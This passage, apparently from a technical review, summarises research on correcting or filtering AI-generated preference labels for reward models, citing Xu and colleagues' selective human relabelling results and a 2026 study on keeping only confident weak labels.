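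Xu and colleagues used the final reward model to label all the data and trained a policy on the labelled data with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had supplied none of the labels, compared each policy's answers with those of a model trained only on example answers. The table shows the win rates on the HH and TL;DR data.

| Labels | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5 | 59.8 |
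| GPT-4o, with doubtful pairs relabelled | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

People relabelled only 6–7% of the pairs, and an independent judge preferred the result. In another test, which started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five cycles with human labels raised the reward model's accuracy on HH from 75.0% to 87.7%, while five cycles without them raised it only to 75.7%. Without new information from people, retraining on a judge's own labels did almost nothing to correct them, just as asking the same rater again would not correct that rater's errors.

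The "human" labels, which served as the better judge, came partly from a reward model, however. Xu and colleagues trained this model on the original human choices, reversed every choice it disagreed with (25% of HH and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth. By that standard, the original raters were right 75% of the time on HH, about the same as GPT-4o, and training on their unaltered choices gave a win rate of only 51.0. Because a reward model had helped set the standard, another reward model could easily learn it.

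Like Cleanlab, the method could miss consistent errors, because the reward model would learn them and its predictions would match the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the labels that best match the reward model's predictions, but this sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch major misunderstandings. Because the method relabels existing pairs, it doesn't test whether exploration finds better answers.

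Another approach is to discard the less confident weak labels instead of correcting them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled comparisons for one with 1.3 billion, and a separate "gold" reward model scored the larger model. The average score was 66.7 with all the weak labels, 70.0 with only the most confident 30%, and 65.7 with human labels. Keeping only confident labels removes many close comparisons but, like a consistency check, it would keep the mistaken choices of a deliberate rater.
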